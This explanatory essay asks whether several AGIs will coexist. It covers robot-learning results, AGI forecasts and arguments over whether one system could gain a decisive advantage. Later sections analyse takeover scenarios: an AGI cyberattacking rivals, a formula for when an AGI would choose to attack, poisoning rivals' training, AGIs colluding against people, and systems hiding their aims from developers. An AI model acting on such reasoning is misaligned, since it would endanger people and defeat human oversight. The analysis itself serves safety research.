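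Instruction tuning strengthened the trend, which also suggests a possible link, because developers use this stage to shape conduct as well as to improve answers. But the test questions measured knowledge and reasoning, so the finding is only a reason to investigate.

Researchers could test for shared aims directly by comparing how models behave, with the same correction for chance. They could put models from different companies in situations where each could break a rule and probably escape notice, and vary the instructions to separate lasting tendencies from assigned goals. If two models each broke the rules in 10% of situations, and did so independently, they would both break them in about 1%. An overlap of 8% would be much stronger evidence of a shared flaw in their aims than identical exam mistakes.

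## Whether software intelligence carries over to robots

The models in those comparisons mostly work with text and images, so we can't infer from their similarity whether the same kind of model could also run a robot. If developers can adapt a general model to a robot with little extra training, embodied AGI will probably be the same kind of model controlling a body. If they have to build physical skill separately, embodied AGI could be a second kind of system and might arrive years after software-only AGI.

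The history of robotics favours the second outcome. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out that computers could reach adult level at draughts or on intelligence tests fairly easily, but nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec attributed it to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, which people now do without noticing the effort. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and may seem difficult only because people aren't very good at it.

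Evolution can't be the whole explanation, because robots have recently become very good at running, which is also an old skill. According to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026), a robot at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, much faster than the human world record. The fastest robot a year earlier needed more than 20 seconds. Yet Karol Hausman, co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, said that picking up a Coke can is "very, very difficult".

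The supply of training data may explain the difference better. Developers can teach balance in simulation. The robotics company Figure trained the part of its Helix 02 system that keeps a humanoid upright in more than 200,000 simulated environments at once, according to The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty*. Handling objects is harder to simulate because it depends on friction, weight and softness, and recordings of it are scarce. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) cites the roboticist Ken Goldberg's argument that language and vision models could learn from the internet, but robotics has no comparable collection of observations paired with the commands that followed them.

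### From camera image to motor command

Many attempts to get around this shortage use a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on pictures and text from the web, then train it further on recordings of robots. Many of these recordings come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely.

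Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a model of this type from Physical Intelligence. If someone asks it to clean the kitchen, it works roughly like this:

1. A planning model chooses the next small step, such as "open the fridge door".
2. An image generator can draw what the scene should look like a few seconds later, for example with the gripper on the handle.
3. A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters combines the instruction and the drawing with views from up to four cameras and the current positions of the robot's joints.
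4. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, called the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in five rounds into the next 50 movement commands.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model then produces a new batch.

Most of the robots in the experiments take 50 commands a second, so each batch covers one second of movement and the model revises it after 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

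An earlier method shows more plainly how a language model can control a machine. Google's RT-2, used in the experiments in *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), outputs movements as text, such as "1 128 91 241 5 101 127". Each number specifies one of 256 steps along a range, for example how far to move the hand to the left or right. If the range were 20 cm, each step would be about 0.8 mm. The model predicts these numbers as it would predict words. The numbers have no fixed physical meaning, so the same string can produce very different movements on two robots.

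Large models are also too slow to catch a slipping cup, so developers commonly use a slow model for planning and a fast one for movement. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives the example of packing a suitcase for London. The slow model checks the weather forecast and decides to pack a rain jacket, and the fast model works out how to pick the jacket up. In Helix 02, the top layer plans, the middle layer sends commands to the joints 200 times a second, and the bottom layer corrects the robot's balance 1,000 times a second.

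This split makes it harder to say whether embodied intelligence is a separate kind. The planner can be a general model much like those that run office agents. The balance network in Helix 02 has only 10 million parameters, was trained on simulation and recordings of human movement, and can't do anything except balance. Because such a robot combines a general model with a narrow one, it matters how much of the physical skill the general model can supply.

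### What web data and other robots contribute

O'Neill and colleagues pooled more than a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot and trained models on data from nine of them. They then tested one robot on skills that only another robot had practised, and separately on unfamiliar objects and surroundings. Their results are old, but they separate the effects of web data and robot data unusually well:

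| Model size | Started from a web-trained model? | Robot data | Skills practised only by another robot | Unfamiliar objects and surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 billion parameters | Yes | One robot | 27.3% | 62% |
| 55 billion parameters | Yes | Nine robots | 75.8% | 61% |
| 5 billion parameters | Yes | Nine robots | 48.7% | 47% |
| 5 billion parameters | No | Nine robots | 0% | 1% |

Training on data from other robots nearly tripled a robot's success on skills found in that data, but did not improve its success with unfamiliar objects. When O'Neill and colleagues removed the dataset that contained most of those skills, success on them fell from 75.8% to 42.8%, so the robot seems to have learned them from another machine. Web training raised success from almost zero to about half of the trials.

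Despite that zero, a robot can learn something without a large language model. A much smaller model, with 35 million parameters and no large web-trained model inside it, had a 50% higher average success rate than the labs' own methods on five small datasets. A big model probably needs web data because there aren't enough robot recordings to train it from scratch. Training on shared data made the small model worse on a robot that already had plenty of data. It succeeded 73% of the time, against 92% for the same design trained on that robot's data alone. The 55-billion-parameter model reached 91%.

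O'Neill and colleagues didn't test any new robots, or robots with very different sensors and ways of moving. Google DeepMind went further in 2025 and trained one model to control a pair of small arms, a pair of larger arms and a humanoid. It tested each robot on tasks that appeared only in another robot's training data. Models trained on a single robot did badly, and the shared model did much better. The humanoid had the least data of its own and gained the most from the other robots' data. But a training method meant to align the movements of different robots helped the humanoid less, which *Gemini Robotics 1.5* tentatively attributes to how different its body is.

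Physical Intelligence's model π0.7 has produced the best result so far on transferring a delicate skill from one robot body to another. The company had collected laundry-folding data mostly with small, light arms and none with a pair of long, heavy industrial arms. π0.7 folded a T-shirt with the industrial arms in 80% of attempts. Ten expert human operators, who also knew the small arms but had never folded a shirt with the large ones, succeeded in 80.6%. People demonstrating the task on the small arms usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth to the table, but on the large arms π0.7 gripped it from straight above, which suits them better.

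The operators were controlling an unfamiliar machine remotely, so matching them isn't the same as matching a person folding a shirt by hand. The skill transferred between robot arms of different length and weight, but all the arms had the same basic type of gripper, with two parallel fingers. The study didn't test whether the skill would transfer to a hand with five fingers.

Ai and colleagues also compared π0.7 with specialised models that Physical Intelligence had trained for single tasks, such as making espresso and building boxes. The general model matched them and was faster at folding varied laundry and building boxes. People who expect one kind of AGI had predicted this result, and robotics was the field where they had the least evidence. But π0.7 had learned partly from recordings of the specialists at work, and it did significantly worse when trained without recordings of earlier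 models' attempts. For now, specialists may still be needed to discover a skill, even if a general model can perform it afterwards.

### Success in unfamiliar homes

Developers used to test most of these models in places similar to those in the training data. *π0.5* (2025), an earlier paper from Physical Intelligence, tested its model only in places that were not in the training data, including three real homes. π0.7 often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks and 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues admit that they can't be certain which tasks are new because there is so much training data.

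π0.7 couldn't cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply asked to, a job that has several stages and takes up to five minutes. But it could carry out the steps when a person talked it through them, with instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The developers then trained the planning model on such instructions for several tasks, and the robot did roughly as well without the person's help. It could already make the movements and had lacked only the plan, which is the part that a better general model could most easily supply.

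Knowledge from pictures and video helped too. The training data for π0.7 showed robots moving food only from a fridge to a microwave. When the developers asked for the reverse, the model needed pictures from the image generator to succeed. The generator had been trained on web images and videos as well as robot recordings, so it could draw a result that no robot in the data had produced.

In September 2026, Figure reported a larger test in which its humanoids tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes they had never entered. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, they completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model that had the same task training but had not first learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour. If the result holds up, it strongly supports transfer from people to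 robots. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the figures come from the company and have not been independently reviewed.

Even a 56% success rate is far too low to be useful. A household that wanted ten chores done a day and tolerated one failure a month would need a rate of about 99.7%.

Success rates also leave out the work of getting each robot ready. Domae and colleagues reviewed 21 systems and groups of methods and found that knowledge of objects and goals is often reusable. The remaining work is to match the model's commands to the robot's controls, get the robot to touch things with the right force, and help it recover from mistakes. A command to move the hand 5 cm may lift a cup with one gripper and knock it over with another. They write that recovery is not yet a central aim of this research.

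If intelligence realism is right, each new generation of models should need less robot data. Web pretraining clearly reduces the amount needed compared with starting from nothing. But most papers report how often a robot eventually succeeded, not how many hours of recording and adjustment it took, so outsiders can't tell whether the effort per robot is falling.

### Brooks on the missing sense of touch

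Rodney Brooks, an early advocate of embodied AI, doubts that more data of the current kind will make robots dexterous. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he criticized plans by companies such as Figure and Tesla to train humanoids on videos of people at work.

He points to three great successes of learning from supposedly raw data: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Each, he says, relied on technology that people had already developed to record something and send it to others, such as telephones, cameras and writing. Engineers therefore knew which parts of the signal mattered. No such technology exists for touch, so nobody can record what a hand feels and play it back to someone else.

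Brooks then argues that people can't be dexterous without touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In an experiment at Umeå University in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. A video of her hands would show how they moved but not the sensations that guided them.

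Brooks concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years away from their first profitable use. He has a commercial interest in the question because his company sells wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why it makes them when humanoids are coming.

The match experiment supports a slightly weaker conclusion than his. Numb fingertips slowed the woman down, but she still lit the match, using her eyes and the feeling in the rest of her hand. However, she had learned to light matches with normal fingertips, an advantage that a robot trained on video would not have.

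π0.7 folds shirts without touch sensors, but this isn't a good counterexample to Brooks's view. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who had already explained that robots can fold laundry because it takes little force, a hand that only opens and closes is enough, and errors of 1 to 3 cm don't matter. π0.7 also peels vegetables and slices courgettes, which is harder to reconcile with Brooks's view because a blade has to press with roughly the right force. However, π0.7 had practised these tasks, and they are still much easier than picking up a match.

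Other replies concern the amount of data. Ai and colleagues trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of their laundry recordings, and on all of them. When each recording was labelled with its speed and quality, performance kept improving as they added worse examples, but without labels the extra data could make the model worse. Developers can therefore train models on clumsy attempts and failures as well as careful demonstrations, which eases the shortage Goldberg described. It doesn't answer Brooks, because adding more recordings without touch doesn't supply the missing touch data.

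Better hardware is a more direct answer to Brooks. Helix 02 has fingertip sensors that detect a force of three grams, and Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the best robot hands now match or surpass the dexterity of a human hand. If so, the mechanical part of the problem is close to solved, and robots could start to collect the touch data that Brooks says is missing. But they would still have to collect it themselves, and robots that nobody can use record very little. Goldberg therefore thinks useful data will accumulate only once engineers have combined learning with traditional methods well enough to make robots reliable.

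Brooks also objected that robots learn to react to what they sense at each moment, whereas people follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. This part of his argument is now weaker than the rest, because the newer systems have a planner. But in the published designs, the planner decides which object to pick up next and the fast network decides how to grasp it, so the fast network would have to make the adjustments he describes.

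### Independent tests in late 2026

Most of the figures so far come from the companies that built the robots. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, published an independent test on November 25, 2026. Unlike those figures, it measured whether general language models can control a robot without being built to do so. *Gemini Robotics* (2025) had already shown that Google's Gemini 2.0 could direct robots by writing code, with no extra training on robot movements.

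Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that nine models each controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands by writing and running programs, while separate software kept it balanced. Each model practiced each of ten household and industrial tasks five times and could save notes for itself. It then attempted the tasks with new room layouts and lighting.

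OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71 points out of 100, including partial credit, and completed 61 of its 100 attempts. It got full marks for playing a toy piano, using an abacus and working at a conveyor belt. All nine models got full marks for navigating a warehouse. None of them put any laundry into a washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The models that put a box on a shelf squeezed it between the robot's palms, without using its fingers. In a separate trial with a dish they knew was fragile, seven of the nine broke it at least once.

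This is close to what Moravec's paradox would predict, except that walking to the washing machine is now one of the easy parts. The scores also rose quickly from one version to the next. September's GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1, and Claude Fable went from 29.1 in version 5.1 to 57.5 in version 5.2. People who expect a single kind of AGI can fairly count this in their favour, since better general models turned out to be better robot controllers, though the gains haven't yet extended to finger control.

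The test is limited because simulated contact can be easier or harder than real contact. A model that writes programs also controls a hand much more crudely than a vision-language-action model does, so the laundry result doesn't show that robots trained on physical data would fail too.

In a small experiment by Robocurve, the model Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in five of ten attempts, which took a median of 16.6 minutes and cost an average of $164 in AI processing. With new tools that let it set the speed and send several commands at once, the same model succeeded in all ten attempts. Each cost about $13 and took about 4 minutes, which is still very slow for this task. So part of the apparent gap between software and physical ability comes from poor connections between model and body, which engineers can fix without a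 better model.

Nobody has yet put the leading vision-language-action models through an equally broad independent test on real robots, so readers have to discount the developers' results somewhat. Understanding AI's interviews with robotics experts are still consistent with those results. The best demonstrations involve tasks that take a person a few minutes at most, whereas human work such as rebuilding an engine can take hours. Companies that sell home robots also expect them to fail at some tasks. Market Business News reports that buyers of 1X's NEO, for example, can schedule remote human supervision for chores the robot doesn't know.

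On this evidence, embodied AGI looks more like an extension of general models than a separate kind of AGI. Web-trained models supply the understanding of scenes and instructions, and increasingly the plans, and some movements carry over between similar arms and grippers. Skilled contact is the exception, and it may turn out to need large amounts of touch data that only robots can collect. If so, systems trained on that data could stay distinct for a long time, even if they also use a familiar language model.

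In the experiments described here, the influence ran from software to robots, but some people expect the reverse. Elon Musk has said that Tesla's Optimus robots could one day reach AGI, and PYMNTS's *Physical AI May Be the Path to AGI, Experts Say* takes seriously the idea that machines acting in the physical world are on a more direct path to AGI than software is.

### Forecasts for software and for robots

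Forecasts offer another way to estimate how far robots will lag behind software. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Only the second question requires robotic ability, but the gap of just over four years may not be a reliable estimate of the extra time needed for robots.

The criteria don't support that reading. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* lists four requirements for the weaker system:

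- pass a Turing test good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests common sense by asking what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

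A single unified system has to do all of this. The later question's criteria are harder to meet, even leaving robots aside. A copy of that question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, requires a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send images and audio as well as text and are instructed to ask difficult questions.

A system counts only once it has met every requirement, so the slowest one sets the date:

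date of the first general AI system = the latest date on which any requirement is met

If forecasters expected software to meet all the non-physical requirements by the middle of 2030, robotics would account for a little over two years of the four-year gap. If they expected the long Turing test to be the last requirement met, robotics would account for none of it. The published dates don't show which of these they expected.

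Robotics could also account for more than four years, because the weaker question may resolve late for reasons unrelated to ability. Training data drawn from much of the web probably includes more than ten SAT exams, and few developers have a reason to train a new model just to meet the question's limit. If software reaches the intended level well before August 2028, the gap between software and robots is larger than the two dates imply.

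The forecasts are also unstable. In Longterm Wiki's saved copies of the Metaculus page, the forecast date for the first general AI system was April 2033 on February 26, 2026, and September 2032 on March 15. That seven-month shift in under three weeks is a large fraction of the gap that people want to explain. Two questions with identical requirements except for the robot would give a much better estimate.

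Forecasts about robots alone differ even more. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself in less than two years. He reasons that once robots can perform individual acts of dexterity reliably, existing AI can chain them into complex jobs. The air fryer experiment supports his claim about chaining, but the independent tests show that robots are still far from performing the individual acts reliably. Understanding AI predicts that the remaining problems will take many years, possibly decades, to solve.

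Gajewski and Brooks could both be right, because doing a task once is much easier than doing it hundreds of times a day for years in a greasy kitchen or a dusty factory. A robot might build a copy of itself in a laboratory in 2028 while humanoids with useful hands keep losing money until the late 2030s.

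## Whether one system will pull far ahead of the rest

Several AGIs can exist at once only if the first doesn't pull far ahead of its rivals or stop them. Forecasts of when the first AGI will arrive don't cover whether there will be a second. A developer that built AGI two months before its rivals might gain only two extra months of sales, or it might use the time to build a permanent lead.

### Bostrom's case for a single winner

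Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) makes the best-known argument for expecting one winner. Katja Grace summarised the argument for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7* (2014). Bostrom asks whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. A project with this advantage could then form a singleton.

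In the historical examples Bostrom considers, the leading project was a few months to a few years ahead of the next. If AI took decades to go from human level to superintelligence, several projects would probably be making that transition at the same time. If it took weeks, the leader might finish before the second project had started. Even a project that had already started could be far weaker when the leader finished, because progress would be speeding up. Bostrom also thinks that a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to use such an advantage to form a singleton.

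Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, set out the opposing view in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He argued that new technologies normally spread because inventors gain more by selling or leasing them than by keeping them secret. A small group that kept one secret would still do further research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless its advantage was enormous. He estimated that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought was conceivable but unlikely.

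Some people cite Christiano to support the view that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, with trade and theft spreading growth across many projects. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could still win. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that one of his key arguments was "importantly flawed".

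Bostrom's arguments for very fast progress have a problem too. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that they are circular, because each is plausible only if some important part of the process is already fast.

### What a lead is worth

Suppose capability grows exponentially, and that two developers are on the same path but one is further along. Then:

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(L/D)

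L is the lead and D is the time capability takes to double. "Capability" means something like the amount of useful work a developer's AI can do in a month.

| Doubling time | Two-month lead | Four-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 1 month | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 week | about 400 times | about 170,000 times |

If capability grows exponentially at a steady rate, a developer with a fixed lead in time stays ahead of its rivals by the same ratio. For example, if capability doubles every four months, a developer that is two months ahead will still be only about 1.4 times as capable in ten years. Exponential growth therefore isn't enough to put one system far ahead of the rest unless its lead is several doublings long.

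The formula also gives the lead that Christiano's figure would require. An increase of 10,000 times is about 13.3 doublings, so his team would need a lead of almost four and a half years if capability doubles every four months, or three months if it doubles every week. A richer developer, with a budget of $100 billion, would need an increase of only 100 times, or 6.6 doublings, which takes a little over two years at the slower rate and less than seven weeks at the faster one.

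But the lead may not stay fixed as the doubling time falls. Followers catch up by reading published research, hiring the leader's staff, copying its products and making the same discoveries. If AI also made all of this ten times faster, a two-month lead would shrink to about six days, and the ratio of the lead to the doubling time wouldn't change. A leader benefits from faster progress only if its own research speeds up more than its rivals' ability to catch up.

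### When AI does the research

A software intelligence explosion is the most plausible way for the doubling time to fall sharply. AI systems would take over the work of improving AI software, the improved systems would do that work better, and progress would speed up without any new chips.

Whether this would happen depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Call the returns to research r, the number of times software doubles in capability when the total research done so far doubles. With a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as capable does twice as much research a month, but the next doubling may also need more research than the last one did. Combining the two effects gives:

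time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, the effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. If r is 2/3, each takes about 41% longer.

Suppose two developers are two months apart, and the follower's next doubling will take four months. The ratio between them then changes like this:

| Returns to research | Ratio now | After 6 months | After 11 months |
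|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing (r = 2/3) | 1.46 | 1.27 | 1.20 |
| Constant (r = 1) | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Increasing (r = 2) | 1.37 | 1.8 | 16 |

The follower is always two months behind. With diminishing returns, those two months matter less and less and the ratio falls towards 1, while with increasing returns the ratio grows without limit. In the last row, the formula gives the leader infinite capability about three weeks after the eleventh month. Limits on chips, electricity and physics would stop the process before then, but the leader might gain a very large advantage first.

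No one has measured r for AI systems that do all their own research, because no such systems exist. There are good reasons to doubt that r would stay above 1 for long. Researchers who think quickly still have to wait for experiments, and experiments need chips. Training also takes time. If training a successor takes three months, a leader with a two-month lead can't complete an extra generation before its rival reaches the same point. Some improvements avoid this delay, such as better tools and scaffolding, or a system that keeps learning as it works.

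Grace asked her readers why intelligence should explode when money, which people also invest to get more of, grows steadily. One answered that a new AI technique could spread at once across far more hardware than it needs. Another said that a mind redesigning itself was a new kind of investment, and that modern economic growth would also look explosive to someone who lived before it began. These replies make an explosion conceivable, but they don't show that returns would be high enough to cause one.

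Progress has sped up in recent years. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, which could explain it without self-improvement. A software intelligence explosion should make the rate keep rising, whereas Epoch describes a single increase.

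### How far apart developers are

For now, the lead changes often. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model led for about seven weeks. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) dates the analysis to July, so these changes span a little more than two years.

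Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o1 held the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. This lead is informative because o1, an early reasoning model, used a new method as well as more training. Grace quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who worked in AI for nine years, as saying that he had never seen one reasonable design choice make a huge difference compared with others. Reasoning models did make a large difference, but rivals soon had them too.

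These counts are per model, so they overstate how often companies overtake one another. If OpenAI replaces its own leading model with a better one, that counts as a change of leader even though no company has overtaken another. The individual scores are more useful. In spring 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.1. The half-point gap between the highest and lowest of these is about 12 days of progress at 15 points a year. A week after Claude Opus 4.7 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which scored 158.2.

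Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are further behind. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. These figures don't quite match, since 8 points would take more than six months at the usual rate. The scores are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 with a confidence interval of 148 to 159, which overlaps GPT-5.5's interval of 155 to 166. Four to six months is a reasonable summary of the gap.

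If developers keep releasing open models four to six months behind the leading ones, anyone with enough computers to run them can stay within about six months of the leader. A lead of four to six months is a factor of 2 to 2.8 if the doubling time is four months, but at least 170,000 if it is one week.

The public scores also leave out systems that developers haven't released. Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software flaws before its public release, and OpenAI used an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra for its work on the Navier–Stokes problem. The leading developer's true lead could therefore be larger than the index suggests, or smaller if its rivals also have better unreleased systems.

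A bigger limitation is that all this evidence comes from companies that want to sell their models. Grace points out that whoever invented writing would have been foolish to keep it secret in order to seize power alone, and selling AI has been the better choice so far. But a developer that believed it was close to a decisive advantage might stop selling its best systems and stop publishing its methods. Its competitors would then learn less from it, and their lag, which had been a few months for years, could start to grow.

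### Why a capability ratio isn't a power ratio

An AI could do more work than all of humanity without giving anyone control of the world. Grace explains that its instances might belong to, and act for, many different parties. If fifty rival companies rent copies of the leading model, its total capability is divided among fifty competitors. The copies contribute to a decisive advantage only if they act together, either for their developer or for aims of their own.

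The owner also has to turn thinking into something that affects other people. Winning elections and buying most of the world's chips both take years. Robots could eventually shorten some of these delays by building factories and more robots. Sabotaging rivals' computers would be much quicker, which is why many discussions of a takeover start with a cyberattack.

One reader of Grace's post suggested that the United States could have dominated the world after 1945 if it had been willing to keep attacking Soviet cities with atom bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and would probably have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years and still didn't rule the world. Grace added that the country was already a large part of the world, so its example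 is weak evidence of what a small group could do.

The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a better example for Bostrom's side, because a few hundred men twice brought down an empire, first the Aztecs and later the Incas. They had help from disease and from local people who rebelled against their rulers. Kokotajlo replied in the same discussion that an AGI could also find allies, for example by advising one side in a war between human factions. So an AI might win with a smaller advantage than it would need on its own.

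Weaker systems can also form alliances against a leader. If a leader is 1.4 times as capable as each of three rivals, any two of them are stronger than it is, provided they can combine their strength. If it is 400 times as capable as each, all three together would pose little threat to it. Coalitions are therefore a good safeguard when progress is gradual, but a poor one in a software intelligence explosion unless they form early.

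### A race between attack and defence

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein approach the problem differently in "The Polarity Problem". They ask whether the first AGI could disable the second before the second is able to protect itself. Their simplest model uses four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time (TT) is how long an AGI takes, once it exists, to become free to act and able to attack or defend.
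- Lag time (LT) is how long after the first AGI's takeoff begins the second one's does.
- Attack time (AT) is how long it takes to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time (DT) is how long it takes to plan and carry out a defence.

The first AGI can strike after TT + AT. The second is safe after LT + TT + DT. Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so one system wins if:

AT < LT + DT

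If defence takes longer than attack, the first AGI wins even if the two start almost together. It also wins if its lead over the second is longer than an attack takes, however good the second AGI's defences would have been.

Because nobody knows these times, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also work with probabilities. Someone who expects a lag of months, and attacks and defences that take days, might be 92% confident that the order of the three times guarantees a single winner. The other 8% could go either way. They also calculate two cases with averages and a margin of uncertainty around each:

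| Lag time | Attack time | Defence time | Chance of a single winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | About 0.3% |

In the second case, the lag and the defence add up to 18 on average, 12 less than the attack time. The combined standard deviation is only about 4.4, so the first AGI would be very unlikely to succeed.

Under this model, today's small gaps look less reassuring. If capability doubles every four months, a two-month lead makes a system only 1.4 times as capable as its rival, but two months is more than enough time for an attack that takes three weeks. The danger depends on whether a system that is only slightly ahead could carry out such an attack at all.

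The model is weakest in its assumptions about attack and defence. It defines an attack as something that permanently disables any rival without a completed defence, and it assumes that a completed defence always works. Real cyberattacks rarely destroy an organisation for good, and its backups may be out of the attacker's reach. Takeoff time also cancels out only because the model assumes both systems take equally long. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter again if the chance of success depended on each side's capabilities.

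They think attackers have the advantage in cybersecurity when both sides spend little, because a defender who fixes one flaw will probably miss the one that the attacker found. Heavy spending may favour defenders, who can eventually find most of the flaws. Recent events give some support to both points. According to Epoch AI, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Claude Mythos Preview. Defenders with early access to a strong model can evidently fix many flaws, but an attacker with sole access to the same model could have chosen from all of them.

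Slowing everyone down can help the defender. In one of the paper's examples, the first AGI needs 100 days to complete an attack, and the second, which is 51 days behind, needs 50 days to prepare its defence, so the first AGI wins by a day. If scarce computing power made attack and defence both take 50% longer, the attack would need 150 days, but the second AGI would be safe after 126 because the lag would still be 51 days.

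An AGI that could win might still choose not to attack. In a later version of the model, it compares the value it places on winning, on failing and on leaving its rival alone:

attack only if the chance of success > (value of peace − value of failure) ÷ (value of winning − value of failure)

Suppose an AGI values winning at 100 and peace at 60. If it values failure at 0, perhaps because others would retaliate, it attacks only when it is more than 60% sure of success. If it values failure at 50, it attacks when it is more than 20% sure.

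Uncertainty about who is ahead also discourages attacks, because a system that prepares an attack while it is behind may leave itself undefended. The frequent changes of lead and the secrecy around internal models add to that uncertainty. Having more rivals also makes it harder for a leader to disable them all. If the rivals' defences are independent, a leader with a 90% chance of disabling each of five rivals would disable all five only about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). But if separately built systems shared a weakness, as their similar mistakes suggest they might, one method of attack could work on all of them.

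### Theft, state control and mergers

Theft could also change the number of AGIs. A trained model is a set of files, so a rival that stole them would almost catch up with the leader. One of Grace's readers compared this with nuclear technology. A country that abandons a shared nuclear project still has to build reactors and obtain fissile material, but one that abandons a shared AI project might only have to steal some thumb drives. The thief would need enough chips to run many copies and enough expertise to train a successor, or it would soon fall behind again.

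Theft tends to increase the number of independent owners, but the stolen copies would keep any flaws and unwanted aims of the original. Break-ins could also have the opposite effect, since an intruder could delete a rival's models or add small errors to their training that the rival's engineers might not notice for months.

Governments may influence the outcome. Bostrom expects powerful states to monitor AI projects, or take them over, if they see an intelligence explosion coming. Large projects are easy to watch, but a small one kept secret from the start might escape notice. He also distinguishes the people who build an AI from those who control it, and a takeover could suddenly change who is in control while the engineers kept their jobs.

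If a government merged three equal developers, the new project would have three times the chips of each and could run three times as many copies of the best model. A threefold increase equals about 1.6 doublings. If each doubling took four months, the merged project would gain the equivalent of a six-month lead over a foreign rival that had been level with the three companies. If each doubling took one week, it would gain only 11 days. Merging therefore does most to create a clear leader when progress is fairly slow. It could also prompt other governments to merge their own developers, leaving a few national projects in place of a dozen companies.

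Company mergers reduce the number of owners in the same way, though the new company might keep several separately trained models. AGIs with different owners could also agree to act as one. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt this, because each AGI would have reasons to mislead the others about its strength, and the leader would still gain by attacking after promising not to. If AGIs could make promises they couldn't break, they might divide up resources according to their strength and enforce the deal together. Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires only a single decision-making body strong enough to solve the world's major coordination problems, so this arrangement would qualify even if all the AGIs survived.

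## Whether many AGIs would hold one another in check

If no AGI pulls far ahead of the others, people will live with several at once. Some researchers think this would be safer than living with one, since AGIs of similar strength could catch one another's mistakes and stop one another from taking over. Others expect each extra AGI to add another chance of disaster, or the AGIs to join forces against people.

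### Why several might be safer than one

The developers of a singleton get only one attempt, because nobody can correct its aims after it takes control. If a badly aligned AGI has rivals of similar strength, it may do only limited harm, and developers can study what went wrong before they build the next one. Engineers have solved few hard problems without such trial and error. Alignment researchers in 2015 could hardly have worked out how to align GPT-4 without seeing any earlier language models. After a few years of practice on those models, developers had methods that worked reasonably well.

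Trial and error works only if people notice the failures and survive them. Developers would learn nothing from a system that successfully hid its aims, and they might build its successor the same way.

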